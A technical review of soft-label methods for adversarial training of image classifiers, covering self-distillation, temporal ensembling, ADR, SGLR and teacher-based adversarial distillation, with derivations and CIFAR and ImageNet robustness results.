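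### Theorems that stop at two classes

Zhao and colleagues support their method with a theorem about one hard and one easy class. If equal smoothing leaves the hard class with the larger error, sharpening its labels and softening those of the easy class narrows the gap between their errors, as long as the hard class still has the larger error afterward. The CCAT proposition and the theory of why robust teachers can fail also concern two classes.

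Such two-class results can't help to choose between ways of dividing the remaining probability, because only one wrong class can receive it. The even, second-best, bilateral and adversarial rules therefore all give the same label to any correctly classified example. The attack also has only one wrong class to push the example toward. Extending the theorem about hard and easy classes to ten classes would require tracking the errors between every pair, because a sharper label for "cat" might reduce confusion with "dog" but increase it with "deer".

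Wei and colleagues use three classes because a feature shared by both of two classes cannot help to tell them apart. They extend their model to more features but not to more classes. A symmetrical extension is straightforward if every pair of K classes shares one feature of its own. The largest budget at which the classifier still uses shared features becomes

ε = ½ ( μ − σ · m/(K − 2) )

where m is the expected largest value among K − 1 independent standard normal draws. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this limit rises from 0.359 for three classes to 0.454 for ten, so hard labels suppress shared features less as the number of classes grows. In photographs, though, an automobile shares far more with a truck than with a frog. A model with that kind of inequality would need a separate weight for each pair of classes, and it could then test whether the label of an altered automobile should favour "truck".

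## Estimating soft labels with the model's own predictions

An adversarially trained network assigns a probability to every class, even when the input is perturbed. For an altered photograph of a cat, it might give 0.6 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and very little to anything else. Using this prediction as the label determines how much probability the original class keeps and which classes get the rest. The label also changes with the perturbation, because the network makes its prediction from the perturbed image.

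The prediction can come from a model trained beforehand, from an earlier checkpoint of the same run (a saved copy of its weights), or from a running average updated during training. In each case the network learns from the output of a similar network, so any mistakes in that output become part of the label.

### Why the predictions may be close to the true probabilities

Dong, Liu and Shang, who argued that inherited labels amount to label noise, also prove that an adversarially trained network can approximate the true label distribution. Suppose a training set contains 100 nearly identical images, 70 labelled "cat" and 30 labelled "dog". The average label, 70% cat, is a fair estimate of the true distribution for each image. A network whose predictions change only gradually between similar images cannot fit the 100 labels individually, so it minimises its loss by predicting close to that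 average.

For N training images and K classes, the total variation distance between the prediction and the true distribution is at most

√( κ · M · K · log(2/δ) / (2N) ) + ( (3/2 − 1/K) · L_θ + L ) · ρε

M is the number of groups of similar images, each with radius ρε (where ρ is at least 1), needed to cover the training set. L and L_θ limit how fast the true distribution and the network's predictions, respectively, can change between inputs. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ in the neighbourhoods of a fraction of at least 1 − 1/κ of the training images.

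The first term is sampling error, which grows with the square root of the number of classes. Going from 10 classes to 100 more than triples it if the number of images stays the same, as it does from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Offsetting that growth would take ten times as many images. The second term is the error from treating all the images in a group as if they had the same true distribution.

For real photographs, the bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. To keep the first term below 1 for half of the CIFAR-10 training images (κ = 2, δ = 0.05), the 50,000 images would have to fall into fewer than about 1,350 groups. For CIFAR-100, the limit is about 135. The groups must also contain more than one class, or their average label is a hard label. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images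 of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. Even if an attack moves two such images towards each other by 0.031 each, a group that contains both needs a radius of at least 0.075, more than twice the perturbation budget. Groups that large make the second term larger. The lemma is best read as an explanation of how a smooth network could learn the right probabilities.

### Two corrections to the prediction

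Dong, Liu and Shang correct the raw prediction in two ways. They soften it with a temperature T, then mix it with the hard label:

q = λ · softmax(z/T) + (1 − λ) · (hard label)

Here λ is the weight of the model's prediction, whereas in CCAT it was the weight of the hard label. A separate theorem supports each correction. The first applies to perturbed examples that the network classifies correctly, for which some temperature brings the prediction at least as close to the true distribution as it was before. The second applies to misclassified examples. If one class holds at least half of the true probability, some λ brings the mixture at least as close to the true distribution as the softened prediction alone.

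As stated, both theorems are trivial, because T = 1 and λ = 1 leave the prediction unchanged, but their proofs establish more. The first proof chooses the temperature that gives the network's top class exactly its true probability, and shows that the resulting label is at least as close to the true probabilities as the hard label is. The second chooses λ in the same way. A network that misclassifies the example must give the correct class less than half of the probability, and therefore less than its true probability. Mixing in some of the hard label raises that class to its true probability.

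Without the condition on one half, this can fail. Suppose the true distribution is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the network predicts (0.42, 0.45, 0.13). The network wrongly picks the second class, but it already gives the first class too much probability, so mixing in any amount of the hard label increases the total error. The condition therefore excludes the most ambiguous images, for which soft labels should matter most. The proof also assumes that the inherited label is the most likely class, so it does not cover attacks that change what the image shows.

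The table shows the calculation for one label, using the settings the method selected for CIFAR-10, T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. The first class is the labelled one, and the true distribution is assumed to be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). One model gives the classes scores of 2, 1 and 0 and so predicts the labelled class, while the other gives them 1, 2 and 0 and wrongly predicts the second class.

| Label | Model is right | Distance from truth | Model is wrong | Distance from truth |
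|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1, 0, 0 | 0.400 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.400 |
| Raw prediction | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.065 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.365 |
| Softened, T = 1.47 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.15 | 0.046 | 0.29, 0.57, 0.15 | 0.313 |
| Softened and mixed, λ = 0.8 | 0.65, 0.23, 0.12 | 0.070 | 0.43, 0.45, 0.12 | 0.170 |

Mixing in the hard label nearly halves the error when the model is wrong and slightly increases it when the model is right. For the wrong model, λ = 0.56 would have been far better, giving a distance of only 0.018. For the right model, the best choice at this temperature is close to no mixing, so a single λ for every image has to be a compromise.

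### The procedure, step by step

The full method is called KD-AT-Auto, for knowledge distillation in adversarial training with automatic settings. It runs as follows.

1. Train a first network by ordinary adversarial training with hard labels.
2. Attack a set of held-out images with ten-step PGD against this network, using a budget of 8/255.
3. Choose the T and λ that give the lowest average log-loss (cross-entropy with the original hard label) on the attacked images.
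4. Start training a new network. For each batch, attack the new network as usual, then pass the altered images through the first network, soften its predictions by T and mix them with the hard labels by λ.
5. Update the new network's weights to match these labels, and repeat the last two steps until training ends.

Log-loss suits the third step because the prediction that minimises its average over many draws from a distribution is the distribution itself. It can therefore measure the overall quality of the predicted probabilities even when the true probabilities for individual images are unknown.

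Choosing λ this way would always give λ = 0, with a loss of zero, because the log-loss is measured against the same hard label that goes into the mixture. Dong, Liu and Shang therefore replace the hard label in the mixture with the predictions of an overfitted network, usually the last checkpoint of a long run of ordinary adversarial training. This network has memorised the hard labels of the training images, and its predictions on new images stand in for the labels those images would have inherited.

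To test whether the same temperature and λ can be used for every image, they overlaid pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes. The mixing proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, are arguably the true label distribution of the resulting image. The best temperature was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 for correctly classified images, and the best λ was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 for misclassified ones. They consider these ranges narrow enough to use a single setting, but labels can differ considerably within the temperature range. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.56 at 1.5. They acknowledge that the corrections improve the labels only on average over the training set, not for each image.

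### Results of tuning the labels

The table shows percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints. "Fixed settings" means the same kind of label with T = 2 and λ = 0.5, both taken from earlier work.

| Image set | Hard labels | Fixed settings | Tuned settings | Chosen T and λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35 / 41.42 | 48.76 / 46.33 | 49.05 / 48.80 | 1.47, 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79 / 19.75 | 25.77 / 23.58 | 26.36 / 26.24 | 1.53, 0.83 |
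| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20 / 15.40 | 17.86 / 17.18 | 18.29 / 18.39 | 1.23, 0.85 |

Tuning almost removes robust overfitting on all three datasets, and most of the improvement at the last checkpoint comes from avoiding this decline in robust accuracy. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 82.7% to 84.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.3% to 58.8% on CIFAR-100, and hardly changed on Tiny-ImageNet. Robust accuracy stayed steady when Dong, Liu and Shang continued training for up to 400 epochs.

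The fixed settings have the higher temperature, but they still give the hard label half the weight. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, they assign the labelled class a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.65, which fits the 2.4-point decline that remains on CIFAR-10. In a search over many values of T and λ, the values that minimised the log-loss also best prevented overfitting, so selecting by log-loss works well.

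A larger network also benefited. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.3% to 54.2% at the best checkpoint and from 46.0% to 53.7% at the last. With TRADES, the best checkpoint improved by only 0.25 points because TRADES already trains on a soft target for the perturbed image.

### Learned smoothening

The fixed settings come from *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Their method smooths the network's scores through distillation from trained models, and its weights through stochastic weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with an average of the weights from many points in training. Their code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting* (2021), takes two pretrained models as input, a robust one with the same architecture as the student and one that had ordinary training, so this is partly a method with separate teachers.

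Chen and colleagues report gains of 3.7 to 6.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 to 2.0 points in robust accuracy across five image sets, two types of perturbation and three forms of adversarial training. Some of the gains in clean accuracy may well come from the ordinary teacher.

Dong, Liu and Shang added their automatic choice of T and λ to this method. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint barely changed, from 49.98% to 50.03%. On SVHN, it rose from 47.9% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint and from 46.5% to 50.1% at the last. Tuning also made the method less sensitive to how the weights are averaged. With a different averaging schedule on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by about one point between the best and last checkpoints under the fixed settings, but by only 0.1 points under the tuned ones.

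### Temporal ensembling

Training a complete model just to produce labels roughly doubles the cost. A cheaper source is the network's own past. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, adapted temporal ensembling, a technique from learning with few or unreliable labels. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each clean training image and updates it after every epoch:

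new average = 0.9 · (old average) + 0.1 · (current prediction)

The last seven epochs account for about half of the weight in the running average of the model's predictions. The loss on the perturbed image is the usual cross-entropy with the hard label, plus w times the squared distance between the model's prediction and this average. The coefficient w rises gradually to 30. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), the penalty takes effect near the first learning-rate cut, when robust overfitting usually starts. Until then, the network learns the easier images from their hard labels.

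At full strength, the penalty almost overrides the hard label. With two classes and an average prediction of 0.60 for the labelled class, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.61 for that class. The method therefore works much like training on a soft label, although the loss still includes the hard label.

On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint and from 41.8% to 49.6% at the last. Label smoothing in the same study reached 49.0% and 44.4%. Smoothing therefore achieved nearly half of temporal ensembling's gain at the best checkpoint, but most of the drop in accuracy between the best and last checkpoints remained. On SVHN, temporal ensembling raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.4% at the best checkpoint and from 38.2% to 50.6% at the last.

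### Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification

The average can also run over the weights instead of the predictions. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, keep a second copy of the network whose weights move a small way towards the current ones at each training step:

averaged weights = 0.995 · (averaged weights) + 0.005 · (current weights)

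The averaged network assigns a soft label to each clean image, and the perturbed version gets the same label. Both the attack and the weight update then use this soft label in place of the hard label.

The method, ADR for short, changes two settings during training. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the temperature from 2.5 to 2 and raises the prediction's weight λ from 0.7 to 0.95. Early in training, the averaged network has learned little, so the high temperature keeps its output close to uniform and the lower λ gives the hard label more influence. Later, the labels depend mostly on what the network has learned about similar classes.

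ADR also corrects λ for each image. If the averaged network's top class has probability p_top and the labelled class has p_y, then

λ for this image = λ − (p_top − p_y)

with a minimum of 0. When the network is right, the two probabilities are the same and nothing changes. When it is wrong, the hard label gets more weight. For the mistaken model in the earlier table, with its softened prediction of (0.29, 0.57, 0.15), the gap is 0.28, so λ drops from 0.8 to 0.52 and the label becomes (0.63, 0.29, 0.08). The labelled class always ends up on top. If g is the gap, the labelled class leads whenever (λ − g)(1 + g) is below 1, and this product equals λ − (1 − λ)g − g², which is never more than λ.

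Wu and colleagues justify estimating the label from the clean image by showing that a robust network's predictions change little under attack. This is convenient, but the label then can't reflect how the attack changed the image.

Labelling adds little training time because it needs only one more pass through the network per batch. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 83 seconds instead of 81 with an 18-layer network, and 610 instead of 575 with a larger one. In five repeated runs, accuracy under 100-step PGD averaged 54.9% with ADR and 52.6% with hard labels. The standard deviations were below 0.2, so random variation between runs does not explain the difference. Under AutoAttack, the gains at the best checkpoint were 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet.

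Some of this gain is possible without soft labels. Even when both networks learn from hard labels, the averaged network is more robust than the current one, scoring 49.9% on CIFAR-10 against 48.8%. ADR raised the averaged network's score to 50.9%. With a larger network, ADR raised it only from 54.0% to 54.1%, though Wu and colleagues had not retuned the settings for that network. They also found that the best temperature and λ depend on the data set, and they have no automatic way to choose them.

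### Self-Guided Label Refinement

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, average predictions, as temporal ensembling does, but include those for the perturbed image. Their method, Self-Guided Label Refinement (SGLR), first mixes the network's predictions for the clean image x and the perturbed image x′, then updates a running average, and finally adds the hard label:

mixed prediction = c · f(x) + (1 − c) · f(x′)

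average = α · (previous average) + (1 − α) · (mixed prediction)

q = r · (average) + (1 − r) · (hard label)

They average the model's predictions over time because they saw that, during ordinary adversarial training, the network becomes more confident in both its wrong and right predictions, and its confidence is more accurate in the middle of training than at the end. The average retains some of the earlier, lower confidence. By their count, their method needs two forward passes per training step and no previously trained model, while learned smoothening needs four passes and two trained models.

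The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. All use an 18-layer network, and each entry gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints. The hard-label result in each row comes from the same study as the method's result.

| Method | Source of the prediction | Hard labels | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD-AT-Auto | A finished model | 47.4 / 41.4 | 49.1 / 48.8 |
| Learned smoothening | Two finished models | 47.7 / 41.8 | 50.4 / 49.8 |
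| Temporal ensembling | Averaged predictions | 47.7 / 41.8 | 50.6 / 49.6 |
| ADR | Averaged weights | 48.8 / 43.2 | 50.4 / 47.2 |
| SGLR | Averaged predictions | 47.7 / 40.2 | 51.2 / 50.2 |

SGLR has the highest figures, but the differences between the methods are too small to rank them. Learned smoothening reached 50.4% and 49.8% when Dong, Xu and colleagues ran it, but Yu and colleagues report 49.3% and 49.4%. That one-point gap for a single method is as large as most of the gaps between methods in the table. The hard-label baselines also differ between studies. On CIFAR-100, SGLR improved the best checkpoint from 22.7% to 27.5%, but its baseline was more than two points weaker than those of Wu and colleagues and of Dong, Liu and Shang.

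### When a network learns from its own mistakes

All these methods share a difficulty: the network that needs correcting also helps to write the correction. In the simplest case, a network labels its own training images with no delay and no temperature. If p is its prediction, the label is q = λp + (1 − λ) · (hard label), and the gradient on the scores becomes

p − q = (1 − λ) · (p − hard label)

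With λ = 0.8, this is one-fifth of the hard-label gradient, so it still vanishes only at full confidence. A label made from the model's own predictions therefore has a softening effect only if it differs from the current prediction, for example because it is computed with an earlier network, at a higher temperature or on another version of the image.

ADR on CIFAR-100 ends with a temperature of 1 and λ = 0.95. If P(x) is the averaged network's prediction for the clean image, the gradient at that stage splits into two parts:

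0.95 · (p(x′) − P(x)) + 0.05 · (p(x′) − hard label)

This holds for images that the averaged network classifies correctly. The first part pulls the prediction for the perturbed image towards the one for the clean image, much as TRADES does. The second part is the hard-label gradient scaled by one-twentieth. Late in training, ADR therefore closely resembles TRADES with a very weak hard label. Wu and colleagues found that ADR lowered the robust accuracy of one heavily regularised TRADES network on CIFAR-10 from 51.3% to 50.6%, and suggest that TRADES already does some of what their labels do.

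A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect to a label with no delay. It makes each label softer than the prediction it came from, and if the network matched that label exactly, the next one would be softer still. With two classes, T = 2 and λ = 0.95, the labelled class's probability would settle at about 0.55, whatever the image showed. Real training doesn't run to that point, but the example shows that the final confidence can depend more on the settings than on the image.

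Errors near the boundary carry over into the mixed labels more directly. In the earlier table, the mistaken model's label still favoured the wrong class after mixing, by 0.45 to 0.43. In general, the labelled class leads only if the model's probability for the wrong class exceeds its probability for the labelled class by less than (1 − λ)/λ, which is 0.25 for λ = 0.8. Otherwise, the new network learns the first one's mistake. Lowering λ to 0.5 would put the labelled class ahead in practically every case, but robust overfitting was worse at that setting. ADR's correction avoids this trade-off by adding more of the hard label only where the network is wrong. However, it treats every disagreement with the hard label as the network's error, even when the attack really has changed what the image shows.

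An overconfident model causes a different problem, because its labels are barely soft even with the tuned settings. Scores of 8, 1 and 0, for example, produce a label of 0.99 for the top class. Lee and Chung, who studied student models taught by separate robust teacher models, also link robust overfitting to overconfident soft labels.

An early checkpoint helps here because a network becomes overconfident on its training images mostly by memorising them. A weakness of KD-AT-Auto is that it chooses T on held-out images but applies it to the first network's training images, on which that network is probably more confident. This difference in confidence grows with later checkpoints, and a fully overfitted network would return nearly the same hard labels that the method is meant to replace. Dong, Liu and Shang use such a network as a stand-in for hard labels when they choose λ.

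Averaging smooths out errors that vary from one epoch to the next, but not those that persist. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that averaged weights also show robust overfitting once the learning rate drops. ADR's average places half of its weight on the last 140 or so training steps, about a third of an epoch, so it overfits along with the network while the rising λ makes the labels depend more on the average. That may be why ADR still loses 3.2 points between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10, while the other methods in the table lose one point or less.

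The weight of the hard label matters most when the soft labels come from the network being trained. When Yu and colleagues raised r, the weight of the prediction, from 0.2 to 0.8, clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 69.1% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3%. KD-AT-Auto gives the prediction a weight of 0.8 without any such loss. The source of the predictions may explain part of this, though the two methods also differ in other ways. KD-AT-Auto uses a finished model, whose predictions are useful from the first epoch, whereas a new network's early predictions are close to random and can hold back its later learning. In SGLR, the attack also targets the network that supplies part of the label, so it distorts the label directly. In KD-AT-Auto, the attack targets the new network and affects the finished model somewhat less.

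Even so, a different network of the same kind makes many of the same mistakes. Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rank correlation was 0.85, so in about 92% of image pairs, both networks ranked the same image as harder. If such networks regularly misclassify attacked images of cats as dogs, neither averaging nor retraining will reveal the error.

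Choosing T and λ by log-loss on held-out images does not provide an independent check either, because those images inherit their labels from their clean versions, and Dong, Liu and Shang consider this kind of label noisy. The choice therefore favors settings that help the network recover the original class after an attack. If an attack turns a cat into something that people would call a dog, the log-loss still counts "cat" as correct.

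## Training on soft labels from a separate teacher

In adversarial distillation, the teacher is usually larger and more robust than the student and stays fixed while the student learns. The teacher makes mistakes, but they don't grow as the student overfits.

T(x) and S(x) are the class probabilities that the teacher and the student predict for a clean image x, y is the image's hard label, and x′ = x + δ is the perturbed image. Setting up a run requires choosing whether the teacher labels x or x′, whether the attack also uses the teacher's label, and whether the loss still includes y.

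### Labelling the clean or the perturbed image

Only T(x′), the teacher's output on the perturbed image, is a label for that image. A method that trains the student's output S(x′) to match T(x) reuses the original image's label, as ordinary adversarial training does, except that the label is soft.

In the earlier example with three bell curves, one point of class A moves towards B in one case and towards C in the other. In both cases, an ideal teacher's T(x) is at a total variation distance of about 0.25 from the true class probabilities, compared with 0.50 and 0.46 for the hard label. T(x) therefore removes about half of the error. The rest remains because T(x) is the same whether the point moves towards B or C, whereas T(x′) would change with the direction and be exactly right in both cases.

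The advantage is smaller with a real teacher. A robust teacher's predictions change little under attack, so T(x′) is often close to T(x). When they differ, either the image has really moved towards another class or the attack has fooled the teacher, and the label isn't enough to tell which. Teachers trained without attacks are so easy to fool that the methods described below use them to label only clean images.

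The student has to train on perturbed images, whether the teacher labels the clean image or the perturbed one. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used a CIFAR-10 teacher with 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The student reached 0.5% when trained to match T(x) on clean images alone, and 41.6% when trained to match it on perturbed images.

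### Five methods in one notation

The table gives the objectives of the best-known methods. CE(y, p) is the cross-entropy between a label and a prediction, and a, λ and c are fixed weights.

| Method | The attack maximises | Training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | CE(y, S(x′)) | (1 − a) · CE(y, S(x)) + a · KL(T(x)‖S(x′)) |
| RSLAD | KL(T(x)‖S(x′)) | (1 − λ) · KL(T(x)‖S(x)) + λ · KL(T(x)‖S(x′)) |
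| IAD | CE(y, S(x′)) | the teacher's guidance, weighted by its reliability on x′, plus the student's own guidance |
| AdaAD | KL(T(x′)‖S(x′)) | (1 − λ) · KL(T(x)‖S(x)) + λ · KL(T(x′)‖S(x′)) |
| IGDM, added to AdaAD | KL(T(x′)‖S(x′)) | AdaAD's loss + c · D(S(x + δ) − S(x − δ), T(x + δ) − T(x − δ)) |

Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) came first, in 2020. It leaves the attack unchanged and replaces the hard label on the perturbed image with T(x), the teacher's prediction on the clean image. The clean image keeps its hard label y. If a temperature τ softens both predictions, ARD multiplies the loss term for the perturbed image by τ², because softening shrinks that term's gradient by a factor of about τ².

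RSLAD (2021) removes the hard label y from both the attack and the training loss. In ARD, the attack pushes the student's prediction away from y, while the student is trained to match a soft label. RSLAD's attack instead finds the image on which the student's output differs most from T(x), which is also the target in the training loss. λ is usually 5/6.

The teacher learned to resist attacks on itself, but the attacks in distillation target the student and change as the student improves. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) reports that the teacher's guidance becomes steadily less reliable during training, and it introduces introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) to address this. IAD gives the teacher less weight where it errs on the student's attacks, and the student relies more on its own predictions as training goes on. The prediction on x′ affects how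 much weight the label gets, but the label itself is still the teacher's prediction on x.

AdaAD (2023) uses the teacher's prediction on x′, both in the loss and at every step of the attack. The attack searches for the image on which teacher and student disagree most. If a perturbation turns a cat into something that both networks classify as a dog, it does not increase the disagreement, so the attack favors other perturbations. This avoids penalizing the student for following a real change of class, but it also misses any mistake that the two networks share.

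The λ in AdaAD's loss is 1 in practice, so the clean term drops out. On CIFAR-100, lowering λ to 0.25 raised clean accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5% but cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.8% to 25.5%. According to Lee and Chung, later work usually drops the clean terms in ARD and RSLAD as well, because they reduce robust accuracy.

### Matching gradients indirectly

The indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM) is an extra loss term that works with any of these methods. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, wanted the student to copy how the teacher's outputs change around an image, as well as the outputs themselves. Near x, a robust network is almost linear, so if J_S is the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs with respect to the pixels,

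S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + J_S δ and S(x − δ) ≈ S(x) − J_S δ

Subtracting gives S(x + δ) − S(x − δ) ≈ 2 J_S δ, and the same holds for the teacher. The added term compares the student's difference with the teacher's, in practice using raw scores rather than probabilities. Suppose the teacher's cat score falls from 3 at x − δ to 1 at x + δ, while the student's falls from 4.5 to 0.5. The student's score changes twice as fast, and the added term pushes it to change more slowly. Each image is compared along only one direction at a time, but the attack keeps producing new directions, so the student's derivatives gradually approach the teacher's.

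For three robust teachers, the linear approximation had an error of 1.2% to 1.6% of the output under random noise of up to 8/255. The error may be larger for adversarial perturbations, which follow directions in which the outputs change fast. Taking points on both sides of x helps because the curvature terms cancel.

Computing the gradients and matching them directly hardly works, although it seems simpler. Added to ARD on CIFAR-100, direct matching raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.8% to 25.3% at best, while IGDM raised it to 28.8%. Large weights on the direct matching term also stopped the student from learning properly. Lee, Cho and Kim also replaced the teacher's difference with zero, which trains the student only to be flat, much as TRADES does. This gave at most 26.0%, so the way the teacher's outputs change provides information beyond a general push toward flatness.

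### What each choice contributes

One set of experiments allows a rough comparison of the choices. Lee, Cho and Kim trained an 18-layer student on CIFAR-100 with a teacher that reaches 38.8% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Label for x′ | Teacher's part in the attack | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | y | none | 55.8 | 18.9 |
| ARD | T(x) | none | 61.5 | 24.8 |
| IAD | T(x), partly the student's own | none | 59.9 | 25.2 |
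| RSLAD | T(x) | T(x) | 60.2 | 26.8 |
| AdaAD, attack on the student alone | T(x′) | none | – | 25.6 |
| AdaAD | T(x′) | T(x′) | 64.4 | 28.1 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | T(x′) | T(x′) | 64.4 | 30.3 |

ARD and the restricted version of AdaAD differ mainly in which image the teacher labels, and labelling the perturbed one adds less than a point. Using the teacher in the attack adds 2.4 points for AdaAD and 2.0 for RSLAD over ARD. The order was the same with a second teacher. The methods also differ in other settings, so these figures don't cleanly separate the effects. But they suggest that an accurate label for the perturbed image is only a small part of what distillation provides.

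Much of ARD's advantage over hard labels may come from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. The 18.9% for hard labels looks like a last-checkpoint figure, since Dong, Liu and Shang's hard-label network had about the same robust accuracy at the end of training and five points more at its best checkpoint.

The hard label y is the only part of the loss that can contradict the teacher, but dropping it matters little if the teacher is nearly always right on the training images. Lee and Chung tested two robust teachers on CIFAR-10 training images altered to fool a student, and the teachers classified 98.7% and 99.4% of them correctly. Accuracy stayed above 94% even on the 20% of images each teacher was least certain about. There would be more reason to keep y if the teacher did badly on its training images or came from a different data set.

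### Teachers trained without attacks

An ordinary classifier has almost no robustness, but it is more accurate on clean images than a robust one and far cheaper to train. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, use one for a method called Low Temperature Distillation. Its loss is

CE(T_τ(x), S(x)) + λ · KL(S(x)‖S(x′))

where T_τ(x) is the teacher's prediction at temperature τ and λ is about 6. This is TRADES with the teacher's label in place of y. The attack still uses y. The perturbed image never gets a label from the teacher at all: the teacher shapes S(x), and S(x′) has to stay close to S(x).

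Chen and Lee argue for soft labels because some clean images are already ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. They therefore want labels that show which classes are similar without spreading probability over irrelevant ones. CIFAR-10 classifiers tend to be very confident, so their predictions need a temperature above 1 to soften them, whereas ImageNet predictions may be soft enough already. Chen and Lee vary only the teacher's temperature and keep the student's fixed to prevent the gradient masking that defeated defensive distillation, an earlier method.

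To choose the temperature, they first train substitute models on clean images with labels at various temperatures, and set an upper limit, τ_max, where clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. They then search between 1 and τ_max for the temperature that gives the lowest value of the full loss. Comparing raw losses favours low temperatures whether or not they make the student more robust, because softer labels raise the lowest possible loss. Comparing robust accuracy on held-out images would avoid this problem.

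The table shows how temperature affected a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Teacher's temperature | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, hard labels | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| 1 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| 3 | 85.5 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 85.2 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 84.7 | 53.6 |
| 12 | 77.5 | 43.9 |
| 15 | 94.7 | 0.0 |

Any temperature from 2 to 8 works about equally well, but robustness collapses above 10. A temperature of 1 already gives well over half of the gain over TRADES, and the teacher's labels are probably close to hard at that setting. The TRADES figure comes from the RobustBench leaderboard, so some of that gain may be due to differences in training rather than to the labels.

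LTD helped more on data sets with many similar classes. Combined with a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.9% to 31.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.2% to 56.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it reached 42.1%, compared with 38.1% for the best earlier network of the same design. Chen and Lee also tried a robust teacher but rejected it because the student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%.

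Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, remove y from the attack as well. Their teacher has the same architecture as the student, and they put the cost of training a robust teacher at about ten times that of an ordinary one. The loss is

β · [KL(S(x), T(x)) + KL(S(x′), T(x))] + KL(S(x), S(x′))

and the attack maximises the last term. Unlike LTD, this pulls the perturbed image's prediction directly towards T(x).

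A second version replaces the divergences with squared differences between raw scores, which can preserve information that the softmax hides. For example, scores of (12, 4, 0) and (12, 0, 4) both give the first class a probability of 0.9997, although they rank the other two classes in opposite orders. An ordinary teacher is likely to be that confident on its own training images, which may explain why the raw-score version did better at every β on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the raw-score version did better at larger β, but the probability version had the highest robust accuracy overall, 25.1%.

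With β = 0.2 and raw scores, the method reached 86.3% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, compared with 84.1% and 50.3% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100 it reached 62.3% and 24.2%, compared with 57.2% and 23.8% for TRADES. An ordinary teacher therefore mostly improves clean accuracy here and leaves robustness nearly unchanged. Raising β to 0.4 increased clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 87.7% but reduced robust accuracy to 49.0%.

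### Using two teachers

If an ordinary teacher is better on clean images and a robust one on perturbed images, a student could learn from both. B-MTARD (2024) minimises

w₁ · CE(T_clean(x), S(x)) + w₂ · CE(T_robust(x′), S(x′))

It adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ during training so that the student learns from both teachers at a similar pace. At each update, it also raises a teacher's temperature by 0.001 if that teacher's labels have lower entropy than the student's predictions, and lowers it by the same amount if they have higher entropy.

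Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, combine two teachers with the information bottleneck. This is the principle that a network's internal representation Z should keep what helps to predict the label Y and discard the rest of the input X:

maximise I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z)

I is mutual information, or how much one variable reveals about another. Because it is hard to compute for a neural network, information bottleneck distillation (IBD), an earlier method with one robust teacher, replaces the first part with cross-entropy with the teacher's labels. For the second part, IBD trains the student to match features from the teacher's intermediate layers, using learned attention weights to determine which student layer should match which teacher layer.

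Takahashi and colleagues keep this feature matching and use a second, ordinary teacher to label the clean images. The label part of the loss is 0.1 · CE(T_clean(x), S(x)) + 0.9 · CE(T_robust(x′), S(x′)). The student matches features from only the robust teacher in "double distillation" and from both teachers in "joint distillation". The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

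| Method | Teachers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | robust | 83.4 / 51.5 | 58.1 / 28.4 |
| IBD | robust | 83.6 / 51.8 | 58.3 / 29.0 |
| Double distillation | both | 84.1 / 51.7 | 59.1 / 28.3 |
| Joint distillation | both | 84.0 / 51.9 | 59.5 / 28.8 |
| B-MTARD | both | 89.5 / 45.1 | 65.3 / 23.1 |

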